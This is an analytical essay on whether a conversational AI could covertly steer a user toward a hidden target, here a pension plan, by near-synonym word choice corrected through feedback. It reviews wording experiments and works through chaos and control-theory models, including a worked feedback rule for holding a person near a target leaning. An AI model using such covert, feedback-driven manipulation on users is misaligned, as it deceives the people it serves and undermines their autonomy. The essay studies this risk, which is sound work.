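# Can feedback from conversations overcome human variability in covert steering by word choice?

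## The claim, the noise objection and the closed-loop reply

Covert lexical steering means shifting a person's beliefs or behaviour toward a chosen target through word choices whose purpose the person does not notice. Choosing words for their effect is common, as when someone writing a sales brochure weighs "cheap" against "affordable". Unlike a brochure writer, a conversational AI system talks with many people individually and writes new text for each of them. Some people worry that a highly capable system could use that position to change what its users believe or do, through nudges too slight for anyone to object to.

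The *noise objection* is that differences between readers and random variation swamp the small effects of word choice, so precise steering fails. The *closed-loop reply* is that a system doesn't need to predict readers accurately if it observes their responses and corrects course. Engineers routinely rely on this reasoning. Whether it also applies to people, and to a tool as weak as the choice between two near-synonyms, depends on several premises that are easy to confuse.

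### One assistant, two pension plans

Suppose an employee has to choose between two workplace pension plans. Plan A pays a fixed income. Plan B invests in shares, and its income rises and falls with them. She asks an AI assistant to explain the two plans, without knowing that its objective is to make her favour Plan A. The assistant may not lie, omit or reorder facts, or recommend a plan. It may only choose between near-synonyms. It can call Plan A's income "steady" or "flat", and Plan B's "variable" or "volatile". Either word would pass a fact-check.

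Her leaning between the plans is the *reader state*, meaning the belief, attitude or disposition that the system is trying to change and cannot see directly. The *outcome* is the belief or behaviour that the steering is meant to produce, here her signature on the form for Plan A. The assistant may not find out whether she signed until weeks later, if at all.

Restricting the case to near-synonyms excludes other kinds of influence. If the assistant told her that a fixed income suits people who plan to retire early, it would be giving her a reason to weigh. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) say that rational persuasion resembles coercion in one respect, which is that both are forthright and the target usually knows that someone is trying to influence her. They define manipulation as hidden influence and count deception as a special case of it,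 since a false belief about Plan B's fees would also steer her without her knowledge. However, a lie about fees differs from the choice of the word "volatile" because she could check the lie against a fee schedule.

Framing is harder to classify. Susser and colleagues list it among the tools of covert influence, yet it often happens in full view. If the assistant headed its answer "Why security matters at your age", the employee would see the slant and could discount it. She would be much less likely to notice the same slant if it came from the words "steady" and "volatile" in an otherwise even-handed explanation. Whether framing is covert therefore depends on the reader as much as on the text, and a pensions lawyer might immediately spot what most employees would miss. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) accordingly treats covertness as the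 degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is attempting to change her behaviour, beliefs or preferences.

*Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) objects to definitions of this sort, arguing that "hidden influence" is an unreliable test for manipulation because it risks catching cases that are not manipulative and missing some that are. The paper adds that, for the idea to be useful, it is crucial to specify exactly what stays hidden from the person. The objection has force against a general theory of manipulation, but covert lexical steering is a narrower notion, in which the purpose stays hidden. The employee sees every word and may well know that wording affects people, but she does not know that these words were chosen to bring her to Plan A.

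The definition also requires a target. *Role Reversals*, in Communications of the ACM, recounts that people have begun to use words common in chatbot output, such as "delve", in their own conversation, but this is drift, since there is no sign that anyone intended it. The target need not come from a human. Carroll and colleagues are mainly concerned with systems that learn to influence people because training rewarded clicks or approval, without any designer intending it. An assistant whose training rewarded sign-ups to Plan A could acquire the pension objective in the same way.

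### The noise objection

In premise form, the objection runs as follows.

1. Any single choice of wording has a small effect on what a reader thinks or does.
2. Readers differ. A word that draws one person toward a plan leaves another cold and puts a third off.
3. The same reader differs from day to day.
4. Errors accumulate over the course of a conversation and in the days after it.
5. Therefore a system cannot steer readers precisely through its choice of words.

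Experiments with wording provide direct evidence of how small the effects are. The second premise is a stronger objection than it may seem. If "steady" moved some readers by three points and others by one, that would be a nuisance for the assistant. It is a much worse problem if "steady" moves some readers the wrong way, say because they watched a parent's fixed pension lose its value to inflation.

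Day-to-day variation comes in two forms. *Process noise* is real change in the reader from causes other than the steering. For example, on Tuesday a colleague boasts about his returns from Plan B, and the employee's leaning shifts. *Measurement noise* is error in the signal about the reader. For example, on Wednesday she types "sounds fine" because her bus has arrived, and the assistant now has a misleading record of her leaning, which hasn't changed.

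Suppose, for illustration, that her leaning is measured on a scale from 0 to 100 and that other causes shift it by about 2 points a day, at random and independently. After 25 days the typical drift is 2 × √25 = 10 points, which hides a 1-point push from the assistant on the first day. This calculation assumes that each shift lasts. If she keeps drifting back to a settled view, the shifts don't accumulate in this way, but the assistant's push fades too.

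*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) uses chaos theory to argue that some limits on prediction remain no matter how intelligent the predictor is. The noise objection is similar, but it requires only ordinary human variability. Its weakness is that all four premises fit a system that chooses its words in advance and can't adjust them, and none concerns what the assistant does after reading the employee's answer.

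### Open loop, closed loop

A heater on a timer runs from six to eight every morning. If someone leaves a window open, the heater still stops at eight and the room stays cold. This is an *open-loop* system, which acts without observing results. A thermostat measures the room's temperature and keeps the heater on until the room reaches the temperature the owner set. This is a *closed-loop* system, in which observed results change the next action. The thermostat needs only a thermometer and a heater, not a weather forecast or a theory of why people leave windows open. *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI*, an essay on the distinction, adds that no physical system is perfectly open-loop, but designers can come close by building systems that ignore weak and unexpected inputs.

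A printed brochure about the two pension plans is open-loop, but the assistant can adjust its wording to the employee's replies. If it calls Plan A "steady" and she writes back that steady sounds a bit dull, it can call the plan "dependable" in its next message. Her remark is a *signal*, meaning anything the system can observe about the reader state, such as a reply, a click or a later purchase. The assistant has to choose its next word before she signs, so it relies on a *proxy*, a quick, observable signal that it uses in place of the outcome. One possible proxy is whether her next question is about Plan A or Plan B.

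*The Manipulation Problem* (Rosenberg, 2023) comes closest in print to the closed-loop reply. It describes a conversational agent that influences a user, senses the reaction, adjusts its tactics and repeats. Rosenberg compares this cycle to a thermostat's, with the user in place of the house and a sponsor's objective in place of the temperature setting. *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (Rosenberg, 2026) extends the loop to smart glasses. In its example, a man shopping for a car overhears a simulated couple in a coffeehouse praising theirs. When his attention rises at the mention of the engine, the couple starts talking about performance.

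Rosenberg's controller has far more ways to influence and observe a person than the pension assistant has. It can introduce new arguments and invent characters, and it monitors faces, pupils and voices. Neither paper measures how closely such a loop could hold a person to a target. The thermostat analogy illustrates the idea, but it does not show that a person responds to words as reliably as a room responds to heat.

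### The reply in five premises

No single author has put the whole reply forward. What follows is a reconstruction from parts that several people have argued.

1. Signals carry information about the reader state. The employee's replies reveal something about which plan she favours.
2. The signals arrive in time to act on. The *delay*, the time between a wording choice and the arrival of a signal about its effect, is short enough for the assistant to correct itself while correction still matters.
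3. Wording has enough authority, in a known direction. *Authority* is how far one permitted change of wording can move the reader state. The assistant must also know whether "steady" moves this reader toward Plan A or away from it.
4. Repetition averages out errors. The assistant can use *redundancy*, which means spreading one intended push over many words, turns, occasions or people so that random errors partly cancel.
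5. All this can stay unnoticed. The corrections and the repetition do not give the purpose away.

If all five hold, the system doesn't need accurate prediction, and human variability no longer stops it from working. According to the closed-loop reply, wording effects are small, readers differ and moods change, but errors need not accumulate, because a system that keeps checking can remove one error before the next arrives.

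A comment on *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, a post about chaos, gives the general principle that the more control one has over outcomes, the less one needs long-range forecasts. Yeung (2017), in *'Hypernudge'*, had already contrasted a static nudge, such as salad placed in front of the lasagne, with data-driven nudges that keep updating. *Risks from AI persuasion* offers some support on signals and timing, describing persuasion as a task well suited to machine learning because it has a short horizon and plentiful feedback. However, that point is about training a system across many users, and the assistant cannot learn from other people's feedback what this employee meant by "sounds fine".

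Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) describe the loop in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*. A service observes behaviour, infers something about the user, adapts what it presents and receives another response. A social media feed mostly selects among existing items, whereas a conversational system can rewrite an item to meet the user's latest objection and ask questions to draw out more information. They think these features plausibly tighten the loop, but they call this a hypothesis and do not claim a demonstrated difference in effect size.

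Two lines of notation tie most of these terms together. Let x(t) be the employee's leaning at turn t, with higher values nearer to Plan A. Let u(t) be the wording, with +1 for the word that is supposed to favour Plan A, −1 for its rival and 0 for a neutral term. Let y(t) be the signal. Then

x(t+1) = x(t) + b·u(t) + w(t)

y(t) = x(t−d) + v(t)

where b is authority, w is process noise, v is measurement noise and d is the delay in turns. Nobody's view of a pension is really a single number, but the model shows where the two sides disagree. A brochure fixes every u in advance, while a closed-loop assistant picks u(t) after it has seen y(t). The noise objection amounts to the claim that b is tiny and differs between readers, even in sign, while w and v are large. For the reply to succeed, the choice of u in the light of y has to make up for that.

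In the thermostat analogy, the first three premises correspond to a thermometer in the right room, recent readings, and a heater that is strong enough and does not blow cold air. The last premise has no counterpart, because a house cannot become suspicious of being heated the way a person can become suspicious of being steered.

### Three targets

"Precise" steering can mean steering the average of a population, the attitude of one person, or one specific act at one specific time. The difficulty depends heavily on which is meant.

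Suppose that the employee starts exactly between the two plans on the 100-point scale, and that the assistant gives her a lasting push of 2 points toward Plan A. Suppose also that chance influences on the day she signs are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points. The push raises the probability that she signs for Plan A from 50 to about 58 per cent, so her choice is still hard to predict. If 100,000 employees in her position received the same push, about 7,900 more of them would sign for Plan A, and chance alone would rarely change the total by more than a few hundred.

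A system can therefore shift an average without knowing any individual. It can compare this month's sign-ups under one wording with last month's under another, and keep the better wording. Differences between readers interfere mainly when they run in opposite directions. If "steady" attracts half the workforce and repels the other half equally, the average doesn't change. Even when the average does shift, it doesn't show which readers changed. Li and colleagues make a similar point about harm, that an average can hide a subgroup that fares worse than the rest.

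Steering one person's attitude demands more, because the assistant has to know which way its words move that particular reader, and other people's reactions are only a rough guide. But it has many turns with her and some room for error. If the aim is for her to prefer Plan A overall, it matters little whether her leaning ends at 60 or 70, or whether it dips for an afternoon.

Steering someone to a specific act at a specific time leaves no room for error and no second chance. The form is due on Friday at noon. The employee must be leaning towards Plan A when she signs, whatever her colleague said at breakfast, and if she signs for Plan B, no later choice of words can undo it. Similarly, a thermostat that keeps a room near 20 degrees all winter may still miss 20 degrees at 9.14 on the morning when someone props the door open. The noise objection is strongest against this third target and weakest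 against the population average, so 7,900 extra sign-ups would be poor evidence that the assistant could make one named employee sign for Plan A on Friday.

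## How much wording matters and how much readers vary

The noise objection depends on two claims: that word choice moves readers only slightly, and that it moves different readers by different amounts or even in different directions. Researchers have run experiments that bear on both claims, though mostly for other reasons. Few of these experiments isolate near-synonyms as strictly as the pension case does. Most compare whole headlines, messages or summaries, so a single swap of "steady" for "flat" probably has less effect than these comparisons suggest.

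### Headlines, texts, survey questions and metaphors

The largest body of evidence comes from Upworthy, a website known for click-bait. Its editors wrote several headlines for each story, showed them to visitors at random and counted the clicks. In *Negativity drives online news consumption*, Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) analysed 12,448 of these trials, covering 53,699 headlines and more than 205 million showings. They counted negative words such as "wrong", "bad" and "awful", and compared headlines for the same story. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3 per cent, while each positive word lowered it by 1.0 per cent.

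Those percentages are relative. The average click rate was 1.39 per cent, so one more negative word would raise it to about 1.42 per cent, or roughly three extra clicks for every 10,000 showings. Even this increase may not be due only to vocabulary, because the editors wrote whole headlines rather than swapping single words at random. Robertson and colleagues adjusted for length and complexity, but a gloomier headline can differ from a cheerful one in other ways. The direction of an effect was also hard to guess. The researchers had preregistered a prediction that words of anger, fear and sadness would increase clicks. Sadness words did, but fear words reduced clicks and the result for anger was inconclusive.

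Getting vaccinated takes more effort than clicking on a headline. *A megastudy of text-based nudges encouraging patients to get vaccinated* (Milkman et al., 2021) compared 19 text-message strategies in one trial of 47,306 patients with upcoming doctor's appointments. The messages included a joke about the flu, an invitation to dedicate the shot to a loved one, and a notice that a shot "has been reserved for you" (slides from IZ Summit Partners, 2023). On average, the texts raised the vaccination rate by 5 per cent in relative terms. The most successful strategy reminded patients twice and told them a shot was reserved for them.

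*A Randomized Trial of Behavioral Nudges Delivered through Text Messages* (2022) gives results in percentage points for about 75,000 patients, apparently from the same set of messages. The average gain over the control group was 1.8 points. The best message, again one with "reserved for you", gained 3.1 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.3 to 4.9. Only 5 of the 19 messages did significantly better than the control, and none did worse. Part of any gain presumably came from receiving a reminder at all, regardless of its wording.

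The best message's lead over the others is also uncertain, because the highest of 19 noisy estimates tends to be high partly by luck. If every message had really added 1.8 points, and the groups were about equal in size, luck alone would typically have lifted the top estimate to about 3 points. Three of the top five messages used the phrase, which is better evidence for it. The nearest thing to a replication is *A 680,000-person megastudy of nudges to encourage vaccination in pharmacies* (2022), in which the same idea won with different people in a different setting. Its top message told people that a vaccine was "waiting for you". However, the winning strategy was two texts sent three days apart, so the trial can't fully separate the effect of the phrase from that of the repetition. Neither experts nor lay people had expected this strategy to win.

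Wording can produce much larger gaps in survey answers. The General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, has asked some respondents about spending on "welfare" and others about spending on "assistance to the poor". Support was about 44 percentage points lower with "welfare". Truthout's *Why people love assistance to the poor but hate welfare* similarly reports that in 2014, 58 per cent of white Americans thought the country spent too much on welfare, but only 16 per cent thought it spent too much on the poor.

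The objection's first premise would be false if near-synonyms regularly had effects this large, but these two phrases are poor synonyms. "Welfare" names a set of government programmes, and one explanation of the gap is that the word reminds respondents of mismanagement and of recipients they consider undeserving. The polling firm YouGov tested a closer pair by asking half its respondents about "government welfare" and half about "government assistance", and found no significant difference. This fits *Gay marriage tends to be more popular than same sex marriage*, an article on survey methods, which says that minor differences in wording often have no measurable effect, but that a term can change answers if it leads people to recall different information or to think of a wider or narrower issue. The article adds that wording has more effect on people who haven't yet considered an issue.

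It is also unclear whether the word "welfare" changes anyone's attitude. A respondent may already dislike welfare programmes and also want to help the poor. In that case, the wording affects which view she reports. Similarly, the word "volatile" might affect what the employee says about Plan B in her next message without changing her leaning.

*Metaphors We Think With* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011) comes closer to covert lexical steering, since it used a single metaphorical word that readers barely noticed. Participants read a short report on crime in a fictional city, which described crime as either a beast or a virus and gave the same statistics in both versions. National Geographic's *Is crime a virus or a beast* reports that 56 per cent of those who read about a virus wanted more law enforcement and the rest wanted social reform. Support for enforcement was higher among those who read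 about a beast. When the researchers asked what had influenced them in the text, most people circled the numbers and only 3 per cent mentioned the metaphor. Further experiments used the metaphor only once, without vivid verbs to reinforce it, and found the same trend.

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning*, ran four follow-up experiments and found no effect of the metaphor. In two of them, they also asked for people's preferences before the text, and found that reading about crime made people favour enforcement more, whichever metaphor the text used. Later replications of the original studies found an effect again, although public opinion on crime had shifted in the meantime. The metaphor may work only under conditions that nobody has yet identified. For an assistant, that would be nearly as bad as a metaphor that never works, because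 the assistant couldn't tell in advance whether a given word would influence a given reader.

### Text written by AI

The largest recent effects appear when people write with a biased AI assistant. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports two experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing. Some wrote unaided, some received autocomplete suggestions that favoured testing, and some read a fixed list of the AI's arguments before they began. On a five-point scale, those who received the suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than the control group. The suggestions had a stronger effect than the list. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30 per cent of participants who didn't accept any suggestions.

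The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The views of people exposed to the AI's bias again shifted toward the AI's position, and the control group's did not. Most of those exposed called the AI reasonable and balanced, and warning people beforehand did not reduce the shift. However, the experiments measured only short-term change.

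*Reactive Writers* (2026) describes how this may happen, based on 19 interviews and 1,291 co-writing sessions. Writers often read and judged the AI's suggestions before they had finished forming their own ideas, then elaborated on what they had read. They felt in full control because they could always edit the text.

Half a point on a five-point scale is a lot, but each suggestion was about 24 words long and could contain an argument, a freedom the pension assistant doesn't have. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) cites a study by Baumler and Daumé III that suggests a single word might have much less effect. People who wrote stories with an AI kept producing stereotypes even when the AI suggested single words that contradicted them.

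*How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the pension assistant's restrictions, because all its texts were factually accurate. The researchers gave 1,912 Americans summaries of two events, the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and a series of student protests in 1968. The summaries came from Wikipedia or from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which wrote them in its default manner, with a liberal framing or with a conservative one. The researchers then asked about related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). Readers of the Wikipedia summaries averaged 3.47, compared with 3.57 for the default summaries, 3.67 for the liberal ones and 3.36 for the conservative ones.

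To compare such results across different scales, researchers divide the difference between two groups by the standard deviation of people's answers. On that measure, the default, liberal and conservative summaries shifted opinion by 0.14, 0.28 and 0.13 standard deviations. A single word choice by the pension assistant would probably have a smaller effect, because a summary can also choose which accurate facts to emphasise, which the assistant may not do. The first premise of the objection therefore looks broadly right for near-synonyms.

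### Do readers respond differently to the same push?

The objection from human variability holds only if people differ in how they respond to wording, not just in what they think. One employee might start at 20 on the pension scale and another at 80, yet the word "steady" could move both up by a point. In that case, their disagreement about pensions wouldn't interfere with steering.

The best evidence that people respond similarly to the same message comes from political persuasion. In *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock (2022) argues from a series of randomised trials that new information moves partisans on both sides in the same direction and by roughly the same amount. In *The Small Effects of Political Advertising are Small Regardless of Context*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 US presidential campaign in 59 experiments on 34,000 people. The average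 advertisement changed a candidate's favourability by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. Attack and promotional advertisements worked about equally well, and effects were similar across viewers' parties and states.

These results count against the claim that small average effects conceal large effects on particular groups. The effect did vary between experiments, with a standard deviation of 0.07 points. If that variation was real and followed a bell curve, about a quarter of the experiments used an advertisement that moved viewers slightly in the unintended direction.

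Other visible characteristics also seem to matter little. *Shared demographic characteristics do not reliably facilitate persuasion in interpersonal conversations* found in eight experiments with 6,139 people that a shared age, gender or race did not meaningfully increase the effect of a conversation, though many campaigners and scholars expect people to be more easily persuaded by someone like themselves. The wording experiments in the General Social Survey also found no consistent pattern in who was affected.

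Shu and colleagues found an exception. Their liberal summaries moved liberals, moderates and conservatives by nearly the same amount, between 0.18 and 0.21 points. Their conservative summaries moved conservatives by 0.17 points but had no significant effect on the other two groups, and further analysis strongly supported a true effect of zero on liberals. An assistant that used the conservative wording on everybody would fail to move many of them. That supports the objection, although no group clearly moved the wrong way.

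Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, claim to have found a backfire effect, in which people whose values clashed with a chatbot's moved the wrong way, hardening their original position. They asked 336 Americans to rate their preferred level of defence spending on an eight-point scale, before and after a conversation with a chatbot. One argued for less spending, one argued for more and one stayed neutral. All three used the same facts, but the first two were told to persuade, so the experiment tested more than word choice.

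The study's comparison group makes this doubtful. Among conservatives who talked to the chatbot that argued for less spending, 34 per cent moved toward more. So did 26 per cent of those who talked to the neutral chatbot, a difference of only three people with 35 in each group. Among liberals, 11 per cent moved toward less spending after hearing the case for more, compared with 13 per cent after talking to the neutral chatbot. Much of the apparent backfire may simply be people giving a different rating the second time. The study also excluded 178 of its 514 recruits because of connection errors, short conversations or unfinished surveys.

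These group comparisons can't show how one person responds, because each participant usually sees only one version of the text. Suppose the word "steady" raises the average leaning toward Plan A by 1 point. Every employee might move by 1 point. One employee in ten might move by 10 points while the rest don't move. Or 55 per cent might move up by 10 points and 45 per cent down by 10. The average is the same in all three cases. If the mixture of responses is also the same among men and women, or among Republicans and Democrats, the averages for those groups will match too, so Coppock's evidence is compatible with any of the three cases.

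If people respond very differently to a push, their answers should usually spread out more than the answers of people who received no push. Wise and colleagues found no such widening: the standard deviation of the change in rating was 1.14 points for the chatbot that argued for less spending, 1.10 for the one that argued for more and 1.14 for the neutral one. This is mild evidence against very different responses. However, if individual effects had varied by half a point around their average, the standard deviation would have risen only to about 1.24, and groups of roughly a hundred people are too small to detect that reliably. Half a point is more than the average effect of either persuasive chatbot, so the second premise could still be true of individuals, even though the evidence from groups is mostly against it.

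### From an average effect to one person

Suppose that people's leanings follow a bell curve and that one choice of words shifts the whole curve up by 0.05 standard deviations, well below the effects that Shu and colleagues measured. About 52 per cent of the treated group would then lie above the untreated group's median, compared with 50 per cent of the untreated group. A randomly chosen treated person would have a higher leaning than a randomly chosen untreated person about 51.4 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the wording had no effect. Even the liberal summaries, at 0.28 standard deviations, would put only about 61 per cent of their readers above the Wikipedia readers' median.

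Variation between people doesn't make the average effect unreliable. Testing more people gives a more precise estimate of the average, but it doesn't reduce how much people vary. Upworthy's data leave almost no doubt that a negative word in a headline attracts more clicks on average, yet the best guess about any one visitor is still that she won't click, whichever headline she sees. Robertson and colleagues draw no conclusions about individuals because their data don't record who clicked.

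The vaccination texts have the same limitation. About 30 in every 100 patients in the control group got a flu shot, compared with about 33 in every 100 who were sent the best message. The text made no net difference for the other 97, who either would have had the shot anyway or still did not have it. A health service can expect about three extra vaccinations per hundred patients, but it cannot identify which patients the text persuaded.

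The 52 per cent figure compares the push from wording with the differences between people, so it doesn't prove that wording can't steer an individual. Most of those differences may have existed long before the conversations began. Suppose employees' leanings have a standard deviation of 20 points, so that a push of 0.05 standard deviations is 1 point. The employee's own leaning might vary by only 2 points from day to day. The push would then be half of a typical day's change, which is small but not negligible. An assistant that talks only to her has to contend with her own variation, not with the differences between her and her colleagues.

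This weakens the noise objection, because an effect that looks too small to use when comparing different people may still be useful within one person. But experiments that measure each person once or twice can't show how much people vary around their own settled view, so we can't infer from them how large a wording effect is relative to that variation.

### Four kinds of noise

The word "noise" in the objection covers four different things. Three of them appear if the signal from employee i at turn t is written as

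y_i(t) = m_i + s_i(t) + v_i(t)

where m_i is her settled leaning, s_i(t) is her temporary departure from it, and v_i(t) is measurement noise. An experiment that measures each person once lumps all three together.

*Stable differences between people* include the settled leaning m_i and how a given word affects this reader. The assistant can reduce its uncertainty about both through observation, because they persist over time. If the employee reliably reacts against "steady", a few clear reactions could reveal this, and the assistant could use another word from then on, even though half of her colleagues like "steady".

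*Change within a person* is process noise. Observation can't prevent such a change but can reveal it afterwards, which helps if the change lasts longer than the gap between observations. An assistant that talks to a user daily can follow a mood that lasts a week, but a mood that lasts ten minutes will have passed by the time she next writes.

Authority may change as well. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) includes an experiment in which students chose between a safe option and a gamble. The description stressed either gains or losses, and students could open information cards before deciding. Among those who opened no cards or one card, choices differed by 19 points between the two wordings. Among those who opened more, there was no clear difference. If the information caused this, the assistant's wording would have less effect as the employee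 read more about pensions. But the students chose how many cards to open, and each topic came with only one wording, so differences between students or topics could equally be the cause. Upworthy's headlines also attracted fewer clicks in the site's later years, and Robertson and colleagues suggest that its style may have worked best while it was new.

*Measurement noise* shrinks as the assistant collects more signals, provided that the errors are independent. The typical error of an average falls with the square root of the number of observations, so averaging four replies halves it and averaging a hundred reduces it to a tenth. Averaging doesn't remove an error that repeats. If the employee is always polite about whatever the assistant describes, a hundred polite replies are as misleading as one. Error is also hard to separate from real change. In the defence-spending study, roughly a quarter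 of the liberals who talked to the neutral chatbot gave a different rating afterwards, but two ratings per person can't show whether they had changed their minds or just used the scale differently.

Heninger and Johnson's argument from chaos theory rests on *sensitivity to tiny causes*. In a chaotic system, a tiny difference at the start grows until it dominates the result. If an error in the assistant's picture of the employee doubled with every turn, a measurement ten times more precise would extend a useful forecast by only about 3.3 turns. A fresh observation later on helps more, because it replaces the old forecast and its accumulated error. Observation can limit this kind of noise over the short intervals between signals, but it can't make a distant moment predictable. The wording experiments do not show whether people's opinions are chaotic in this sense, because ordinary random influences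 would produce similar results.

A choice between two boxes on a form can also be sensitive to small influences without any chaos. If the employee is evenly balanced between the plans on Friday, something trivial may decide her choice, such as which plan the form lists first. Small pushes have their greatest effect on people who are evenly balanced. A push worth 0.05 standard deviations of that day's chance influences would raise the probability that she signs for Plan A from 50 to 52 per cent. If she started two standard deviations away from choosing Plan A, the same push would raise the probability only from about 2.3 to 2.6 per cent.

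## What feedback can correct and what it cannot

In 2023 an essay about pinball set off a dispute over the main claim of the closed-loop reply, that control doesn't require accurate prediction. The dispute shows what feedback can achieve in principle. Whether it achieves as much with a tool as weak as word choice depends on quantities we can identify with a very simple model.

### Predicting a pinball and controlling one

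In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Jeffrey Heninger reduces the pinball table to three round disks, each 2 cm in radius and 5 cm from the next, with a ball that bounces between them without friction. Because the disks are curved, a tiny error in the player's aim changes the angle at which the ball hits, and the rebound doubles that error in angle. By the time the ball reaches the next disk, the error in its position has grown at least fivefold. An error the width of an atom therefore grows to about 2.4 cm after 12 bounces, which is more than the radius of a disk, so nobody can tell whether the ball will hit the next disk or miss it. More intelligence wouldn't help, since the rules are simple and the only thing missing is the ball's exact starting position.

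Heninger concluded that someone who can't predict the outcome can't plan a strategy that works consistently. Critics objected that good pinball players keep a ball in play for a very long time without forecasting its path. One commenter on Heninger and Johnson's essay about superintelligence pointed out that the expert keeps the ball where the flippers can still act on it. Heninger had already explained that professionals do this by catching the ball on a flipper and aiming it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers. This avoids the parts of the table where the motion is chaotic.

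The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Heninger's three disks have no flippers, so the 12-bounce limit applies to an open-loop player, who launches the ball and then watches. Heninger is right that no launch can settle the thirteenth bounce. But the critics have in mind a closed-loop player, who has flippers, and they are right that this player doesn't need the launch to settle it. Professionals succeed by keeping the ball away from the disks, so their success doesn't show that anyone could control it while it is among them.

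Applied to people, Heninger's argument rules out long scripts planned in advance. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), from AI Impacts, the research group that published the pinball essay, considers a story in which an AI's remark slightly changes the listener's tone of voice in her next conversation, starting a chain of events that ends in catastrophe. It calls this sort of plan ridiculous because some step in the chain will depend on a chaotic system. The same objection would defeat a pension assistant that tried to secure Friday's signature with one perfectly chosen word on Monday. It is much weaker against an assistant that talks to the employee every day. Similarly, AI Impacts accepts that people can partly control the weather, for example by seeding clouds, if they adjust what they do daily, even though nobody can forecast it more than about ten days ahead.

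AI Impacts also argues that chaos makes people harder to manipulate. One way to manipulate someone would be to simulate her brain, try many messages on the simulation and send the one that worked best. This method fails if chaos makes an accurate simulation impossible. A closed-loop assistant doesn't need the simulation, because it can try a word on the employee herself and read her answer. However, it can't discard bad attempts before she sees them.

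AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) reviews evidence on everything from single neurons to traffic and finds both chaotic and non-chaotic behaviour at every scale. It says that people might be controllable even if they are not predictable, provided the controller can supply the same kind of input as the disturbances that chaos amplifies, and can do so before the error grows too large. In parts of the brain, errors grow within a second. AI Impacts judges complete control of a brain impossible because it would take several inputs every few seconds, some of them microscopic and inside the skull. But if the microscopic disturbances average out at some larger scale, the disturbances that matter come from a person's surroundings, and somebody who shapes those surroundings could correct for them.

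The assistant only has to change which of two pension plans the employee prefers, which doesn't require complete control of a brain. That preference may be quite stable even if the neurons behind it fire chaotically. If it shifts because a colleague boasted about his shares, then words are the right kind of input and a daily conversation may be fast enough. Nobody in the dispute offers evidence that opinions behave this way. The critics have shown that an unpredictable system can be controlled if the inputs are fast and strong enough, but not that near-synonyms meet that condition.

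### The simplest model

The two equations from the first section become simpler if the leaning is measured as a distance from the target, in points on the 100-point scale, and if signals arrive without delay:

next state = state + push + process noise

signal = state + measurement noise

Suppose the process noise has a standard deviation of 1 point per step, the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 10 points, and all errors are independent with a mean of zero. Even if the employee were exactly on target, about one reply in three would make her appear more than 10 points away.

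Without feedback, the random shifts accumulate. Because the shifts are independent, their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) add. If each step has a standard deviation of 1 point, the variance after 100 steps is 100 × 1² = 100, and the typical distance from the target, or *spread*, is √100 = 10 points. After 400 steps the spread is 20 points, and it keeps growing.

Now let the assistant push back by a fixed fraction k of each reading. If k is 0.1 and the reading puts the employee 10 points above the target, the assistant pushes her down by 1 point. After each step, three things make up her new distance from the target: a share 1 − k of the old distance, k times the measurement error, and fresh process noise. The variance V therefore settles where

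V = (1 − k)²V + 100k² + 1

which gives

V = (1 + 100k²) / (2k − k²).

If k is 1, the assistant treats every reply as an accurate reading. V is then 101 and the spread is about 10 points, because the assistant pushes in response to its own measurement errors. If k is 0.01, it barely reacts, and the spread settles at about 7. The best value is about 0.095, where V is 10.5 and the spread is about 3.2. A linear rule that also used earlier readings would do no better in this model, because previous pushes have already used the information in those readings.

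This is the most support the model gives the closed-loop reply. The measurement error is three times the spread that the assistant maintains using those measurements. A signal doesn't have to be accurate to be useful for control, as long as it keeps arriving and the assistant doesn't overreact to any one reading.

How well feedback works depends heavily on the errors being independent and averaging zero. If politeness makes the employee seem 5 points keener on Plan A in every reply, the assistant will hold her about 5 points short of the target indefinitely. Whether real replies contain such a consistent bias matters more to the assistant's success than how noisy they are.

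A delay adds uncertainty that no filtering can remove. Suppose each signal describes the employee's leaning 20 steps ago. The assistant can estimate that earlier leaning as accurately as it could estimate the current one without a delay, but the leaning has since gone through 20 unobserved random shifts, each with a variance of 1. These raise the variance of the assistant's error from 10.5 to 30.5, and the standard deviation from about 3.2 to 5.5.

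To do even that well, the assistant has to remember the pushes it made during those 20 steps, because their effects haven't shown up in the signal yet. If it ignored them and applied the 9.5 per cent rule to readings that were 20 steps old, it would keep pushing long after she had passed the target, then overshoot in the other direction, and the swings would grow without limit. People do the same with an unfamiliar shower when they keep turning the tap because the water hasn't warmed up yet. With this delay, a rule that ignores past pushes is stable only if k is below about 0.077. A real signal about a pension choice may take far longer than 20 turns to arrive, if it arrives at all.

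### When the pushes are too small

So far the assistant has been free to push as hard as its rule requires. Readings are typically about 10.5 points from zero and k is 0.095, so the typical push is 1 point, as large as the random shift it has to counter. If no permitted change of wording moves the employee by more than 0.1 points, the assistant can't follow its rule.

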